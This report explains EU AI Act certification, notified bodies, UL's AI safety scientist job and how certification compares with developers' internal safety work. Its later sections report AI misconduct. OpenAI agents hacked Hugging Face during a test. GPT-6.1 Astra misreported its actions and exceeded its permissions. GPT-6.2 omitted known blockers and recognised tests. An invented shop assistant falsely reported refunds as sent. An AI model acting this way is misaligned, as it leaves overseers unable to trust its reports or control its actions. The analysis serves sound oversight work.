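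### How a firm becomes a notified body

A firm that wants to assess high-risk AI applies to the notifying authority in the member state where it is established. It must show that it is independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the systems it assesses. It can't help design those systems or sell consulting that would compromise its judgement. It needs permanent staff with relevant experience of AI, data and the Act's requirements, and enough in-house expertise to check the work of any outside specialists. It must carry liability insurance, unless the state assumes the liability or does the assessments itself.

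According to Springlex's *Article 30 Notification procedure*, the authority may notify only firms that meet all these conditions. It must tell the Commission and the other member states which activities and types of AI the firm can assess. They then have two weeks to object if the firm has an accreditation certificate, or two months if it relies on other evidence. The Commission gives each notified body a number and keeps a public list, according to the European Commission's *Article 35*.

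The Omnibus added codes that define what each body may assess. One set identifies the legal category, such as remote biometric identification or emotion recognition. Another identifies the technology, with separate codes for images and video, text, generative AI, and emerging types, including AI agents. To assess the stadium system, a firm would presumably need the codes for remote biometric identification and for images and video.

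Accreditation supports a firm's case for designation but does not replace it. In March 2026, DEKRA (2026), a German testing and certification firm, announced that the Dutch Accreditation Council had accredited it for the three categories of biometric AI. DEKRA described itself as "authorized" to carry out conformity assessments, and Biometric Update's *DEKRA to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems* repeated the claim. A member state still has to designate DEKRA before its certificates count under the Act.

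Before a firm is designated, it can still sell a service like BSI's biometric pilot. BSI follows the Annex VII procedure, reviewing the technical documentation, the quality management system and, where applicable, the model's capabilities and datasets. BSI says a successful assessment results in the Union certificate and an attestation that the management system meets Article 17. Until a member state designates BSI, however, the service can only help a company prepare, according to Biometric Update.

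The stadium company could use the pilot as practice. BSI might find that the test set contains too few older faces, and the company could collect more before the duties apply, which could save months. But once a notified body's certificate was compulsory, the company could not use the pilot's result to put the system on the market. BSI has also not promised to accept the same evidence later without repeating the work.

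### How ready the system was in late 2026

Neither BSI nor DEKRA had announced a designation by mid-October 2026. Biometric Update also listed AI services from SGS, TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland, but didn't describe any of these firms as a notified body under the Act. Other firms may have obtained designations with less publicity, but the large certifiers were still selling tests, preparation and voluntary assessments.

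Part of the delay came from governments. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reported in August 2025 that some member states were behind in appointing the authorities that designate notified bodies, and firms can't apply until those authorities are in place. The Omnibus lets a firm apply once for designation under both the AI Act and a product law, where the product law provides for this. Bodies that already assess products such as medical devices can assess the AI in them under certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

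The standards are late too. Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing them through a joint committee. The Commission requested them in 2023 and wanted the work finished by April 2025, but the first draft for public comment, on quality management, came out only in October 2025. In July 2026 the EU's legislators gave the delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties, which had been due to start that August. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate isn't a substitute for these standards, because only a standard cited in the Official Journal gives a presumption of conformity.

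Legal 500 points out that the Omnibus fixes the new dates regardless of when standards are published, and advises companies not to plan on another extension. If there are no suitable standards or common specifications in December 2027, the stadium company will need a notified body. If no notified body has the right codes, the company will have no ordinary way to put a new system on the market.

The Act will cover systems already on sale before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although providers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Under the Omnibus, a company that has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the date can keep selling that model unchanged without further certification. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay on the market for years without any conformity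 assessment. Few software companies leave a product unchanged for that long, but the rule gives them a reason to describe their updates as minor.

The Omnibus removes machinery from the products that must meet the AI Act's requirements directly, and directs the Commission to write matching requirements into the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act. The Machinery Regulation still requires a notified body to assess certain safety components that use machine learning and whose behaviour can evolve. The maker of a robot arm that slows down when people approach may therefore need a notified body's certificate under machinery law.

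### Does self-assessment leave a gap?

No one outside the company that develops a recruitment tool has to examine it before employers start using it. Such a tool can affect more people than a stadium camera, and someone it wrongly rejects will probably never find out why. The person who decides whether it complies may work for a manager under pressure to launch it quickly. Even an honest company can miss a bias it didn't think to test for.

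The Act does include some checks after sale. National authorities can demand the documentation and order a company to withdraw its product, and fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But authorities have to know which products to investigate. A wrongful arrest after a false face match will probably attract attention, while a pattern of slightly lower rankings for women may be visible only to someone with data on thousands of applicants.

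Defenders of self-assessment usually argue that outside assessment costs money and that there are too few qualified assessors. If every recruitment, credit and exam-scoring system needed a notified body in December 2027, many would have to wait, and the fees and delays would hurt small companies most. Medical devices give some idea of how long the queue could get. *Conformo.ai Launches AI Platform to Help Notified Bodies* (2026), a press release from a company that sells software to these bodies, cites a Commission survey in which 71% of notified bodies reported that a certificate takes more than 13 months. The press release also estimates that 51 bodies have over 15,000 applications in progress, or nearly 300 each.

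The same press release weakens the argument about scarce assessors. It puts the review of technical documentation at six to ten weeks and attributes most of the remaining time to finding gaps, sending questions and waiting for manufacturers to answer. Conformo.ai has an interest in this explanation because its software checks for gaps at the start. If the explanation is right, better applications would shorten the wait without any new assessors.

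The shortage of assessors is a good reason not to require outside assessment for everything in 2027, but not to rule it out permanently. The Act lets the Commission extend all or part of the Annex VII procedure to the other uses in Annex III, after considering how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. The Commission can't learn much about how well self-assessment prevents harm from companies' own declarations. National authorities could help by picking self-assessed systems at random and repeating the companies' tests on new data, which would need far fewer assessors than examining every system before sale.

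Notified bodies would close only part of the gap. They can miss serious problems, as one did with faulty French breast implants, and the Act sets no numerical limit on bias for them to enforce. But an outside assessor could still ask the recruitment company why it chose a particular measure of fairness, and rerun the test with applicants who had taken career breaks.

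## The work of an AI safety scientist at a certification firm

An assessor who questions a company's measure of fairness, or reruns its tests on harder cases, needs to know how people build AI models. Certification firms usually use the title auditor, assessor or project engineer, but UL Solutions chose "AI Safety Scientist". UL Solutions (2025) advertised the job, in a new Center of Excellence in AI Safety, on 17 June 2025, more than four months before it published UL 3115. Most of the duties are those of an engineer who takes customers' products through certification, although the title suggests research.

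### What UL Solutions asked for

The scientist assesses customers' products against safety principles such as reliability, robustness, transparency, explainability and bias management. UL Solutions also expects the scientist to certify products, write the documentation, manage the projects and train junior colleagues. The scientist's commercial duties include contributing to the company's revenue, telling clients what a project will cost and promoting UL's other services.

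The scientist must also keep up with standards and regulation, which change quickly. The advertisement asks for familiarity with the "U.S. AI Executive Order". This presumably means President Biden's 2023 order, which President Trump revoked five months before the advertisement appeared.

Applicants need a degree in data science, computer science, statistics, mathematics or engineering, and at least five years' experience developing AI in industry. The long list of technical skills includes Python, SQL, older methods such as random forests, and transformers, the design behind today's language models. Experience in testing, inspection and certification is only "a plus". UL asks for knowledge of how conformity assessment works for AI safety, but it doesn't mention audit training, hazard analysis or adversarial testing.

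The fullest copy of the advertisement also lists data mining and "building and optimizing classifiers", which are odd tasks for someone who judges other people's models. They may come from a general data science advertisement, and UL Solutions left them out of a shorter version. The scientist could still use these skills in an evaluation, for example by mixing a customer's training data with records from the past month and training a small classifier to predict which set each record came from. If the classifier does no better than chance, the two sets are probably similar. If it is right 90% of the time, conditions have changed since the customer trained its model, and the old test results may no longer apply.

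### One file from start to finish

Several sentences in the advertisement appear word for word in UL's *Engineer Project Associate*, a 2026 advertisement for an engineer who works on circuit protection and electrical distribution products. UL seems to have modelled the new job on the old one. The electrical engineer sets the scope of a project, drafts a plan of investigation, estimates the cost and time, arranges or witnesses tests, tells the client where the product falls short, and writes the reports. UL calls this person the "Project Handler of record".

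An invented example shows how the same work might go for AI. A company applies to certify software that controls the ventilation in an office tower. The product is similar to but simpler than Omniconn's certified platform, which brings sensors, fire panels, heating and cooling into one dashboard. The invented software predicts how many people will be in each room and saves energy by supplying less fresh air to rooms predicted to be empty.

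The scientist and the company first agree on the scope of the evaluation. The company wants a certificate for its whole platform, but only the ventilation control uses a trained model. The scientist also has to check whether that model can close a damper that the fire system needs open to clear smoke. If it can, the evaluation should cover the connection between the two systems, even though the fire system contains no AI.

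Next, the scientist matches evidence to each requirement. For a requirement about sensor failure, the company offers the record of a test in which a carbon dioxide sensor stops sending data and the software switches to a fixed schedule. Evidence for other requirements may be harder to find. BSI's research, reported by Biometric Update, found that just 28% of business leaders knew which data sources their companies used to train or deploy their AI. Their engineers may know more, but the scientist can't assume that anyone recorded those sources.

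The scientist then asks the company's engineers what happens if the sensor keeps sending the same normal reading while the room fills up, instead of stopping. The test record doesn't cover this case. Software can easily detect a missing value, but a wrong and plausible one looks like any other reading. Someone who has spent five years building models has probably overlooked this kind of failure, or fixed the problem after a colleague overlooked it.

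At the demonstration, the engineers unplug a sensor and the software behaves as promised. The scientist then asks them to freeze the sensor's reading instead and simulate a meeting of thirty people. The software keeps supplying too little air, so the scientist records a nonconformity. The record should give the requirement, the software version, the conditions and the result in enough detail for someone else to repeat the test, because a general statement such as "the AI handles sensors badly" would not help the engineers or a reviewer.

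A week later the company sends a fix that makes the software treat any reading that hasn't changed for twenty minutes as a fault. The scientist asks the company to repeat the demonstration that failed, and also asks what happens at night, when readings in an empty building really do stay almost constant. If the new rule raises forty false alarms overnight, the building's staff will soon switch it off. The scientist must also find out whether the company retrained the model while making the repair, because the earlier test results would then be for a different product.

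The report lists the version, the evidence, what was out of scope, and the failure and its repair. UL's public documents support some of these steps better than others.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Agree the scope, cost and dates | The AI advertisement covers cost and dates; UL's electrical advertisement adds scope |
| Map evidence to requirements | UL's account of the Qcells evaluation |
| Question the customer's engineers | The AI advertisement mentions technical discussions with clients; the form they take is inferred |
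| Witness a demonstration | The AI advertisement and the Qcells account |
| Record a nonconformity | UL's electrical advertisement; inferred for AI |
| Judge the fix | Inferred: UL lets customers fix problems before it decides, so somebody has to check the result |
| Write the report | The AI advertisement |

The inferences also draw on the general process for product certifiers in ISO/IEC 17065, which iTeh Standards' *EN ISO/IEC 17065:2012* summarises.

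### Why somebody else makes the decision

Under ISO/IEC 17065, a person who evaluates a product can't also review the evaluation or decide on the certificate. The scientist therefore can't certify a product alone, although UL's advertisement says that the scientist will certify products "by performing the evaluation".

By the end of a project, the scientist has worked with the company's engineers for weeks, may have come to like them, and has accepted dozens of their explanations. This makes it hard to notice that an explanation from the second week was weak. A colleague who sees only the file doesn't have this history. Separate review also forces the scientist to write things down, because the reviewer can't rely on spoken assurances. And it gives the scientist some protection from pressure by an impatient customer, because the scientist can't grant the certificate.

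According to *Product Certification Accreditation Program*, guidance from the American accreditor ANAB, the separation between evaluator and reviewer applies to each application individually. A scientist can therefore evaluate ventilation software in March and review a colleague's file on a chatbot in April. UL's electrical engineers may similarly sign as "Reviewer of record" on assigned files. The reviewer can also work for another organisation, which helps a small team, but must have full information about the evaluation. If the ventilation software contains a component that another body has certified, the reviewer needs more than the certificate.

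European Accreditation (2019) advised that a supervisor who silently watches a colleague's audit can normally review it afterwards, but one who offers the audit team an opinion can't. Its later answer, *Question 42.3 Participation of clients in the committees in charge of decision* (2021), allows a committee to make the decision as long as no member took part in the evaluation or is a client of the certifier. The standard lets the same person review the evaluation and make the decision, so two people are enough to handle a whole file.

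*Trust but verify*, an article on management system certification from the ICC, which develops America's model building codes, calls the certification decision "the last firewall". The article means protection for the certifier, from malpractice and liability among other things. Review by a second person also helps protect the public, but only to a limited extent. If the scientist never asks about frozen sensors, the file will still contain a neat test record for missing data, and the reviewer could easily approve it.

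The rule also doesn't stop the person who wrote the requirements from reviewing products against them. In August 2026, UL Solutions' *Principal Engineer*, an advertisement for a gas detection specialist, listed both drafting requirements, including outlines of investigation, and serving as a "Qualified Certification Reviewer" among the job's duties. The author of a requirement probably understands it at least as well as anyone, but is also the person least likely to notice what it leaves out.

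### What the scientist may not do

ISO/IEC 17065 bars a certifier from offering consultancy to its clients. IAS's *ISO/IEC 17065 Sample Checklist* (2021) defines consultancy to include helping to design, manufacture, install, maintain or distribute a product to be certified. The scientist can report that the ventilation software fails when a reading stops changing, but can't write the twenty-minute rule that fixes it, because the certifier would then be judging its own work.

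UL's advertisement describes the job as evaluating and "guiding the design and development" of AI products. Such guidance could conflict with the rule against consultancy, though UL may only mean that customers learn from its findings, as they do in any evaluation. An accredited certifier would break the rule if its scientist told a customer which model to use and then evaluated the result. ANAB reads the rule strictly, and says an accredited certifier's website may not even link to the website of a firm that offers such consultancy. It is unclear whether the rule applies to work under UL 3115, since UL may not be accredited for it.

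A scientist who finds a dangerous weakness can write it up and recommend against certification, but only the customer can repair it. The job therefore has little in common with what many AI researchers mean by safety. It seldom involves inventing alignment methods, which are techniques for making a model pursue the goals its developers intend, and it doesn't involve retraining a customer's model to behave better.

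### Similar jobs at other organisations

Other certifiers divide the work differently. TÜV SÜD's partnership with the testing company QuantPi suggests that QuantPi measures how a system behaves and TÜV SÜD's engineers judge whether the measurements support certification. TÜV SÜD acknowledges that there are few established procedures for turning AI test results into evidence a certifier can use, so its engineers will have to rely more on their own judgement than colleagues who test boilers do. BSI has assessors who measure the answers of language-model applications, and BSI and SGS have auditors of AI management systems, who might never run a model.

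UL's nonprofit arm, UL Research Institutes, employs people whose work is closer to research. It launched its Digital Safety Research Institute in February 2022 to study the risks of AI, big data and autonomous systems. Jill Crisman, who had been in charge of planning AI research at the US Defense Department, became the institute's executive director that September (UL Research Institutes, 2022). On 2 November 2026, UL Research Institutes (2026) announced Kevin Dixon's appointment to the post.

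Researchers at the institute test AI systems without waiting for a manufacturer to apply. UL Research Institutes' *Lead Research Scientist in AI*, a 2026 advertisement, describes a job designing independent test programmes, with a focus on the systems that could do the public most harm. The scientist also has to win grants, publish at leading conferences and run competitions in which other researchers try to solve a safety problem. A more junior post, described in UL Research Institutes' *AI Research Engineer*, involves reading reports of incidents with language models, forming hypotheses about the causes, and building tests based on those hypotheses.

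A researcher of this kind might read about people falling ill in a badly ventilated office meeting room, suspect that a sensor had stuck on one reading, and publish a test that any certifier could use. The scientist at UL Solutions would be more likely to find the fault in one product before anyone fell ill, but could tell only the customer and colleagues, because customers' records are normally confidential.

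| Role | What the person produces | Usual access |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety scientist, UL Solutions | A report on one product | The customer's documents, code reviews and demonstrations |
| Assessor of language-model applications, BSI | Measurements of an application's answers | The finished application |
| Auditor of AI management systems, SGS or BSI | Findings about how an organisation works | Staff, procedures and sampled records |
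| Researcher, Digital Safety Research Institute | Published tests, tools and papers | Incident reports, and models the researcher can obtain |
| Safety researcher, frontier developer | Safeguards, changes to training, test results | Often the model's internal workings and unreleased versions |

Safety researchers at frontier developers, which build the most capable general-purpose models, have deeper access than anyone else in the table. They can test a model during training, look inside it for the cause of a failure, and try a fix the same afternoon. A researcher who moved to a certification firm would still use their ability to design tests and their distrust of good scores, but would have to stop fixing the problems they found. They would also have to work from requirements someone else wrote, and accept that a product can meet all of them and still worry the person who examined it.

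An auditor moving into research would bring skill in tracing claims to their evidence and writing findings that a stranger can check. But without experience training models, they would struggle to get hired for most research posts.

### Pay, and whether there are enough people

| Job | Experience asked for, with a degree | Salary | Target bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety scientist, UL Solutions | 5 years developing AI | $125,800 to $167,700 | 10% |
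| Electrical project engineer, UL Solutions | 3 years in the industry | $75,500 to $90,000 | 5% |
| Principal engineer for gas detection, UL Solutions | 5 to 10 years in gas detection | $142,000 to $155,000 | 20% |
| AI research engineer, Digital Safety Research Institute | PhD and 3 years | $98,562 to $135,523 | None advertised |
| Lead research scientist, Digital Safety Research Institute | PhD and 6 years, or a lower degree and more experience | $131,186 to $180,381 | None advertised |

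The lowest salary for the AI safety scientist is about 40% above the highest for the electrical project engineer, although the job board lists the electrical post as part-time. With target bonuses included, the gas detection specialist post pays about as well as the AI post, at $170,400 to $186,000 against roughly $138,000 to $184,000. UL evidently pays well for deep knowledge of any product, so the AI safety scientist's higher pay doesn't necessarily mean that people who understand both machine learning and certification are scarce.

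The hiring requirements are better evidence of a shortage. UL requires five years of AI development experience and treats certification experience as optional, which suggests that it didn't expect to find many applicants with both and thought certification easier to teach. It also made training junior staff part of the job. TÜV SÜD went to an outside company for AI testing. The separate competence rules for AI auditors in ISO/IEC 42006 also suggest a shortage.

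None of this shows how large the shortage is. Certifiers also compete for the same people to fill other roles. In August 2026, UL Solutions' *Senior AI Engineer* (2026) advertised a post in Dublin building AI tools for the company's own business. Few people can have all the qualifications listed in another 2026 vacancy, UL Solutions' *Principal Engineer* for the "Industrial Metaverse": expertise in AI, cloud computing, digital twins and cybersecurity, and ideally at least ten years' experience of related products and standards.

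A firm can partly work around the problem by pairing a machine learning specialist with an experienced certification engineer. On the ventilation file, the specialist would think of the frozen sensor, and the engineer would know to ask about the smoke damper. But each file also needs a reviewer who understands it and took no part in the evaluation, so this arrangement takes three people. European demand for such people will grow as December 2027 approaches, because notified bodies will need them on their permanent staff.

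## How certification differs from a developer's internal safety work

Certification firms and AI developers may run similar tests, but for different purposes. Internal safety work covers everything a developer's own staff do to find out what could go wrong with a system and fix it, including research, testing, changes to training, safeguards and release decisions.

The table compares this work with certification for a typical product. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training.

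| | Internal safety work | Certification |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What could go wrong, and how do we fix it? | Does this meet the requirements? |
| Who sets the criteria | The developer, which can revise them | A standards committee, a legislature or the certifier |
| Access to weights and training data | Full, if the company trained the model; little, if it buys the model in | What the customer supplies or the law requires |
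| Timing | From the first design to the last day of use | Usually one finished version, then surveillance |
| Power over the product | Can change, delay or cancel it | Can refuse, suspend or withdraw a certificate |
| What the public sees | Whatever the developer chooses or has to publish | Usually the certificate and its scope; the report goes to the customer |
| Who answers for errors | The developer, to customers, regulators and courts | The certifier, for how it did the assessment; the developer still answers for the product |

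### Where the differences matter most

A certifier's evaluation ends once the assessor has good enough evidence for every requirement on a list. A safety team has no such end point, since nobody can list everything that might go wrong with a language model, and in practice it may stop because time has run out. But it can look into whatever worries it. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a document describing the model's tests, risks and safeguards, covers familiar topics such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. It also covers what the model tells users when its search tool is broken, and whether it communicates with other AI agents when nobody intended it to, a topic few people would have written a requirement about before agents started doing it.

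Certification also starts late, normally when a company applies with a finished or nearly finished product. Some of the trouble with frontier models has come earlier. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's internal agents that were supposed to be completing a cybersecurity test hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. Many of the known incidents of this kind involved models that OpenAI never meant to release, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report. A product certificate would not have covered those incidents because there was no product to certify. An auditor of OpenAI's management system could have asked how the company ran such tests, but would probably have seen only a sample of the records.

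OpenAI's own staff can act before a model is released. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and another before public release. The company now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the closed environment. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company also paused a large training run and restarted it on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place.

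The developer can also retrain the model, add a filter or limit who may use it, while an accredited certifier is not allowed to help with repairs. In September 2026 Anthropic released one model as two products, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two explains that Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI tightened the default restrictions on its GPT-6.2 models for a similar reason. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that this made them less helpful than GPT-6 Astra, even with permitted cybersecurity work.

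Because the developer controls the AI system, it also bears most of the responsibility for it. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face incident one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. It is unclear how far a court would hold a certifier responsible for a faulty AI system.

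### A customer-service assistant, examined twice

Suppose an online kitchen appliance shop builds a customer-service assistant on a supplier's language model. The assistant answers questions, looks up orders and can refund up to £50 without human approval. The shop controls the assistant's instructions, the documents it can consult and the tools it can use, but can't see the model's weights or training data.

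Before launch, the shop's team lists what could go wrong. The assistant might refund the wrong person, reveal somebody's address, or tell a customer that a metal dish is safe in a microwave. The engineers read a thousand old conversations between customers and staff and turn some of them into tests. They also read the supplier's system card, where a section on broken tools gives them the idea of switching off the order database during a test. When they do, the assistant invents a delivery date. They rewrite its instructions and add ordinary code that blocks any delivery date that isn't in the database. They enforce the refund limit in code too, because a customer may be able to persuade a language model to ignore a limit that appears only in its instructions.

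After launch, the team compares each week's conversations with the payment records. In the fourth week, an engineer finds that the assistant told 31 customers a refund was on its way, but the shop never sent the money. All 31 had written on a Monday morning, when the payment system is slow. The assistant's refund requests had timed out, and it had reported success anyway. The team pays the customers and changes the software so that the assistant can confirm a refund only after the payment system returns a receipt number.

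A certifier would probably miss this fault. It appears for a few hours a week in the connection between two systems, and customers don't complain until they notice that the money hasn't arrived. The payment system responds in time during a demonstration on a Wednesday afternoon. A good assessor would ask what happens when it doesn't, but only someone comparing the live records would learn that the assistant had already been wrong 31 times.

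The certifier arrives six months later and first records the version of the assistant, the supplier's model behind it and how the shop uses it, since the certificate will cover nothing else. The certifier then turns to the requirements. For human oversight, the certifier asks how a customer reaches a person and who can switch the assistant off. For the product's life cycle, the certifier asks to see what the shop does when the supplier replaces the model. For data protection, the certifier asks for a list of every place where the shop keeps customers' conversations, with how long they are kept and who can read them.

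The assessor finds a problem when asking about data protection. The shop promises customers that it will delete their conversations after 90 days, and it does delete them from its main database. But the engineers copied several thousand, with names and addresses, into their tests, and a contractor has a copy on a laptop. The engineers knew about the promise and used the tests every day without connecting the two. They also had a reason not to think about it much, since removing the names would take days and might spoil some of their best tests. The assessor gets no benefit from the tests and has a requirement to work through, so asking about the data is routine.

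### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not release the model, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, because it didn't always tell users truthfully what it had and hadn't done. It was also worse at staying within its permissions. It pushed ahead with tasks without asking and sometimes turned to outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. However, it was better at finishing difficult tasks alone and less "lazy". Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its permitted scope and stopping it from giving up when it meets an obstacle.

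OpenAI's decision involved no certificate, and a certifier might not have reached it. A certifier could have failed the model only if the requirements limited how often a model may misreport its actions or exceed its permissions. OpenAI didn't need a written limit because it could compare the model with its predecessor and had the authority to stop.

On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a page on "blocker deception". The card's overview, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI is investigating why, according to Infobae. If the shop moves its assistant from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2, it should first rerun the test with a slow payment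 system.

This fault resembles one of the two that stopped OpenAI from releasing GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 may well have it in a milder form, but readers can't tell whether it does. The accounts of Jain's interview give no scores or pass mark, and Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the Wall Street Journal didn't say which two evaluations the model had done worse on. The public can't test GPT-6.1 either, since it was never released.

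The company's reasons are even harder to check. Outsiders can't tell how much the test results influenced the decision, how much a summer of embarrassing incidents did, or whether OpenAI would have done the same if a rival had been about to launch a better model. They also hear mostly about the releases that a company stops. If staff raise similar worries about another model and managers overrule them, the company has little reason to announce it. OpenAI has since agreed to let four outside evaluators examine parts of its internal work. But according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of them, Apollo Research, can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

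Certifiers are no more open about failures than developers. If UL Solutions finds that a product doesn't meet UL 3115, it tells the customer but normally not the public. OpenAI gave a fuller explanation of what was wrong with GPT-6.1 than a certifier would likely give for a product it rejected.

### Thresholds that a developer sets for itself

Anthropic sets out some of its criteria in advance in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes levels of dangerous capability. The company's system cards compare new models with these levels. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported that the model was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already released and judged to pose very low alignment risk (the danger that a model will act against its developer's intentions). It also reported that Opus 5 showed no new concerning alignment properties.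 Comparing a new model with an earlier one is a sensible way to avoid repeating work if the comparison covers the abilities that matter. In this case, Anthropic chose the abilities, ran most of the tests and drew the conclusion.

A developer can also change the thresholds. A model used to reach the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons if it could significantly help people who wanted to make them. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the model before Opus 5, the test became whether a model could substitute for experts of whom the world has only a few. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, says this weakens the policy because a model has to be more capable to reach the new threshold, and rejects Anthropic's explanation for the change. The system card calls the change a clarification, while the policy calls it a revision.

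Anthropic may be right that most attackers lack expertise, and a company that learns more about a danger should update its criteria. But Anthropic updated its criteria while deciding how to classify its own model. A company seeking a certificate can't change the requirements, because somebody else owns them. UL Solutions can revise UL 3115 at any time, but the revision applies to all its customers.

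A developer's own thresholds can still work against its commercial interests. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the level the company calls Critical for cybersecurity. A model at that level, given the right tools, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level, and the company's own rules required it to add stronger safeguards as a result.

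### How each depends on the other

An assessor can examine only the evidence that exists. If the shop's engineers had never compared conversations with payments, the file would contain no record of the 31 missing refunds, and an assessor would have no reason to ask about them. The file would look better than one from a team that had searched and found a fault. An assessor should treat a long list of faults found and repaired as a good sign, and ask more questions when the list is empty. This matters most when the assessor only reviews documents and runs no tests to make up for those the developer skipped. In May 2026, UL Solutions' chief scientist described the company's service as a review of documents only.

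Certification also helps internal teams. Engineers who want a week to document who may switch off an AI assistant often lose out to colleagues who want to build a new feature, until a large customer asks for a certificate. An assessor has also seen other companies' products and may recognise a fault that a company with only two engineers has never seen.

Some developers have begun to borrow certifiers' methods. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The company calls full safety cases an aspiration for now.

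### NVIDIA's inspection laboratory

NVIDIA makes chips and software for self-driving cars and robots, and runs the Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab, which inspects products that other companies build with that technology. The American accreditor ANAB accredited the lab on 2 January 2025 under ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies. The lab's work resembles a certifier's, but NVIDIA supplies part of the products it inspects.

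The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020, which ANAB used, sorts inspection bodies into three types by their independence.

- Type A bodies are third parties. They may not design, make, supply, install, buy, own, use or maintain the items they inspect, or have close ties to a company that does.
- Type B bodies form a separate part of a company that does some of these things, and inspect only for that company.
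- Type C bodies also belong to such a company, but they don't have to be a separate part of it and may inspect for other companies. They must keep inspection apart from their other work, and the person who designed or made an item can't inspect it.

ANAB's *Certificate of Accreditation* (2025) classifies NVIDIA's laboratory as a "Type C (second party) body". As of June 2025, its inspectors inspected products by reviewing documents. For most of the listed automotive work, they checked products against NVIDIA's own safety manuals and requirements, which NVIDIA had derived from international standards. For AI in safety functions, the accreditation scope lists ISO/PAS 8800, the specification for AI in road vehicles, but no NVIDIA document.

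Suppose NVIDIA inspects another company's camera for self-driving cars, and NVIDIA's manual tells the company to check that the images reaching the computer are fresh. NVIDIA's inspectors know the manual well, so they can quickly see where the camera's design departs from it, but they are unlikely to notice a hazard that the manual leaves out. NVIDIA also has an interest in the camera passing, because it benefits when products that use its chips reach the market.

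Accreditation doesn't remove that interest. ANSI's *ANAB Accredits NVIDIA Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab* (2026) says that the accreditation independently verifies the laboratory's competence, consistency and impartiality. "Independently" here describes ANAB's verification, not the laboratory. To be impartial, a Type C body has to reach its findings objectively even though it belongs to a company with a stake in the outcome.

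The laboratory's findings can also become part of a third party's assessment. NVIDIA says a sensor maker can use the laboratory's report and certificate as evidence for the final certification of a system. SGS (2026) announced that its brand CertX had joined the programme in July 2025 to recognise such reports, and that certification bodies can use the results in their broader assessments. Because the laboratory is not a third party, its certificate records an inspection and does not certify the product. A certifier that relies on it remains responsible for its own decision. But a buyer who sees only the final certificate may not realise that one of the product's suppliers did some of the checking, and should ask which findings came from the laboratory.

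### Does certification turn safety into box-ticking?

Some engineers complain that certification makes people work for the certificate instead of for safety. The shop's two engineers might spend a month writing forty documents for the certifier instead of reading conversations, and the refund fault would last a month longer. Over time they might also learn what assessors ask about and stop worrying about anything else. Another problem with AI is that a model may recognise a test and behave better during it. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra did, and a test that stays the same for years is probably easier to recognise than one an engineer invented last week.

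Defenders of certification reply that fixed criteria make evasion visible. If the shop is required to test the assistant whenever the supplier changes the model, and it doesn't, a reviewer can see the gap in the file. A team that sets its own agenda can drop the same test to meet a deadline, and its managers may never find out. The cases from 2026 support this reply. Critics could object to Anthropic's new threshold because they could compare its wording with the old one. They can't do the same for the bar that GPT-6.1 failed and GPT-6.2 passed, because OpenAI didn't say where the bar was in its public explanation of the decision.

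The reply is strongest when outsiders can read the requirements and companies must report results. UL sells the text of UL 3115, so relatively few people will notice if a revision makes it easier to pass. A company can meet a requirement to have a test procedure by writing one, but it will find it much harder to meet, with paperwork alone, a requirement to report how many of 3,000 randomly chosen conversations contained a false statement about a refund. The complaint about box-ticking is therefore mainly an argument for fewer documents and more measurements. Even under the best requirement, testing would have caught the shop's Monday fault only if the sample included Monday mornings and somebody checked the assistant's statements against the payment records.

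## Outside evaluation and audit of frontier AI developers

Outside organisations examine frontier models and the companies that build them, but they publish findings instead of issuing safety certificates, and the companies largely decide how much access they get. No developer has announced a safety certificate for a frontier model like the UL Mark on a smoke alarm. Anthropic has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but it covers how the company manages AI and doesn't certify any version of Claude.

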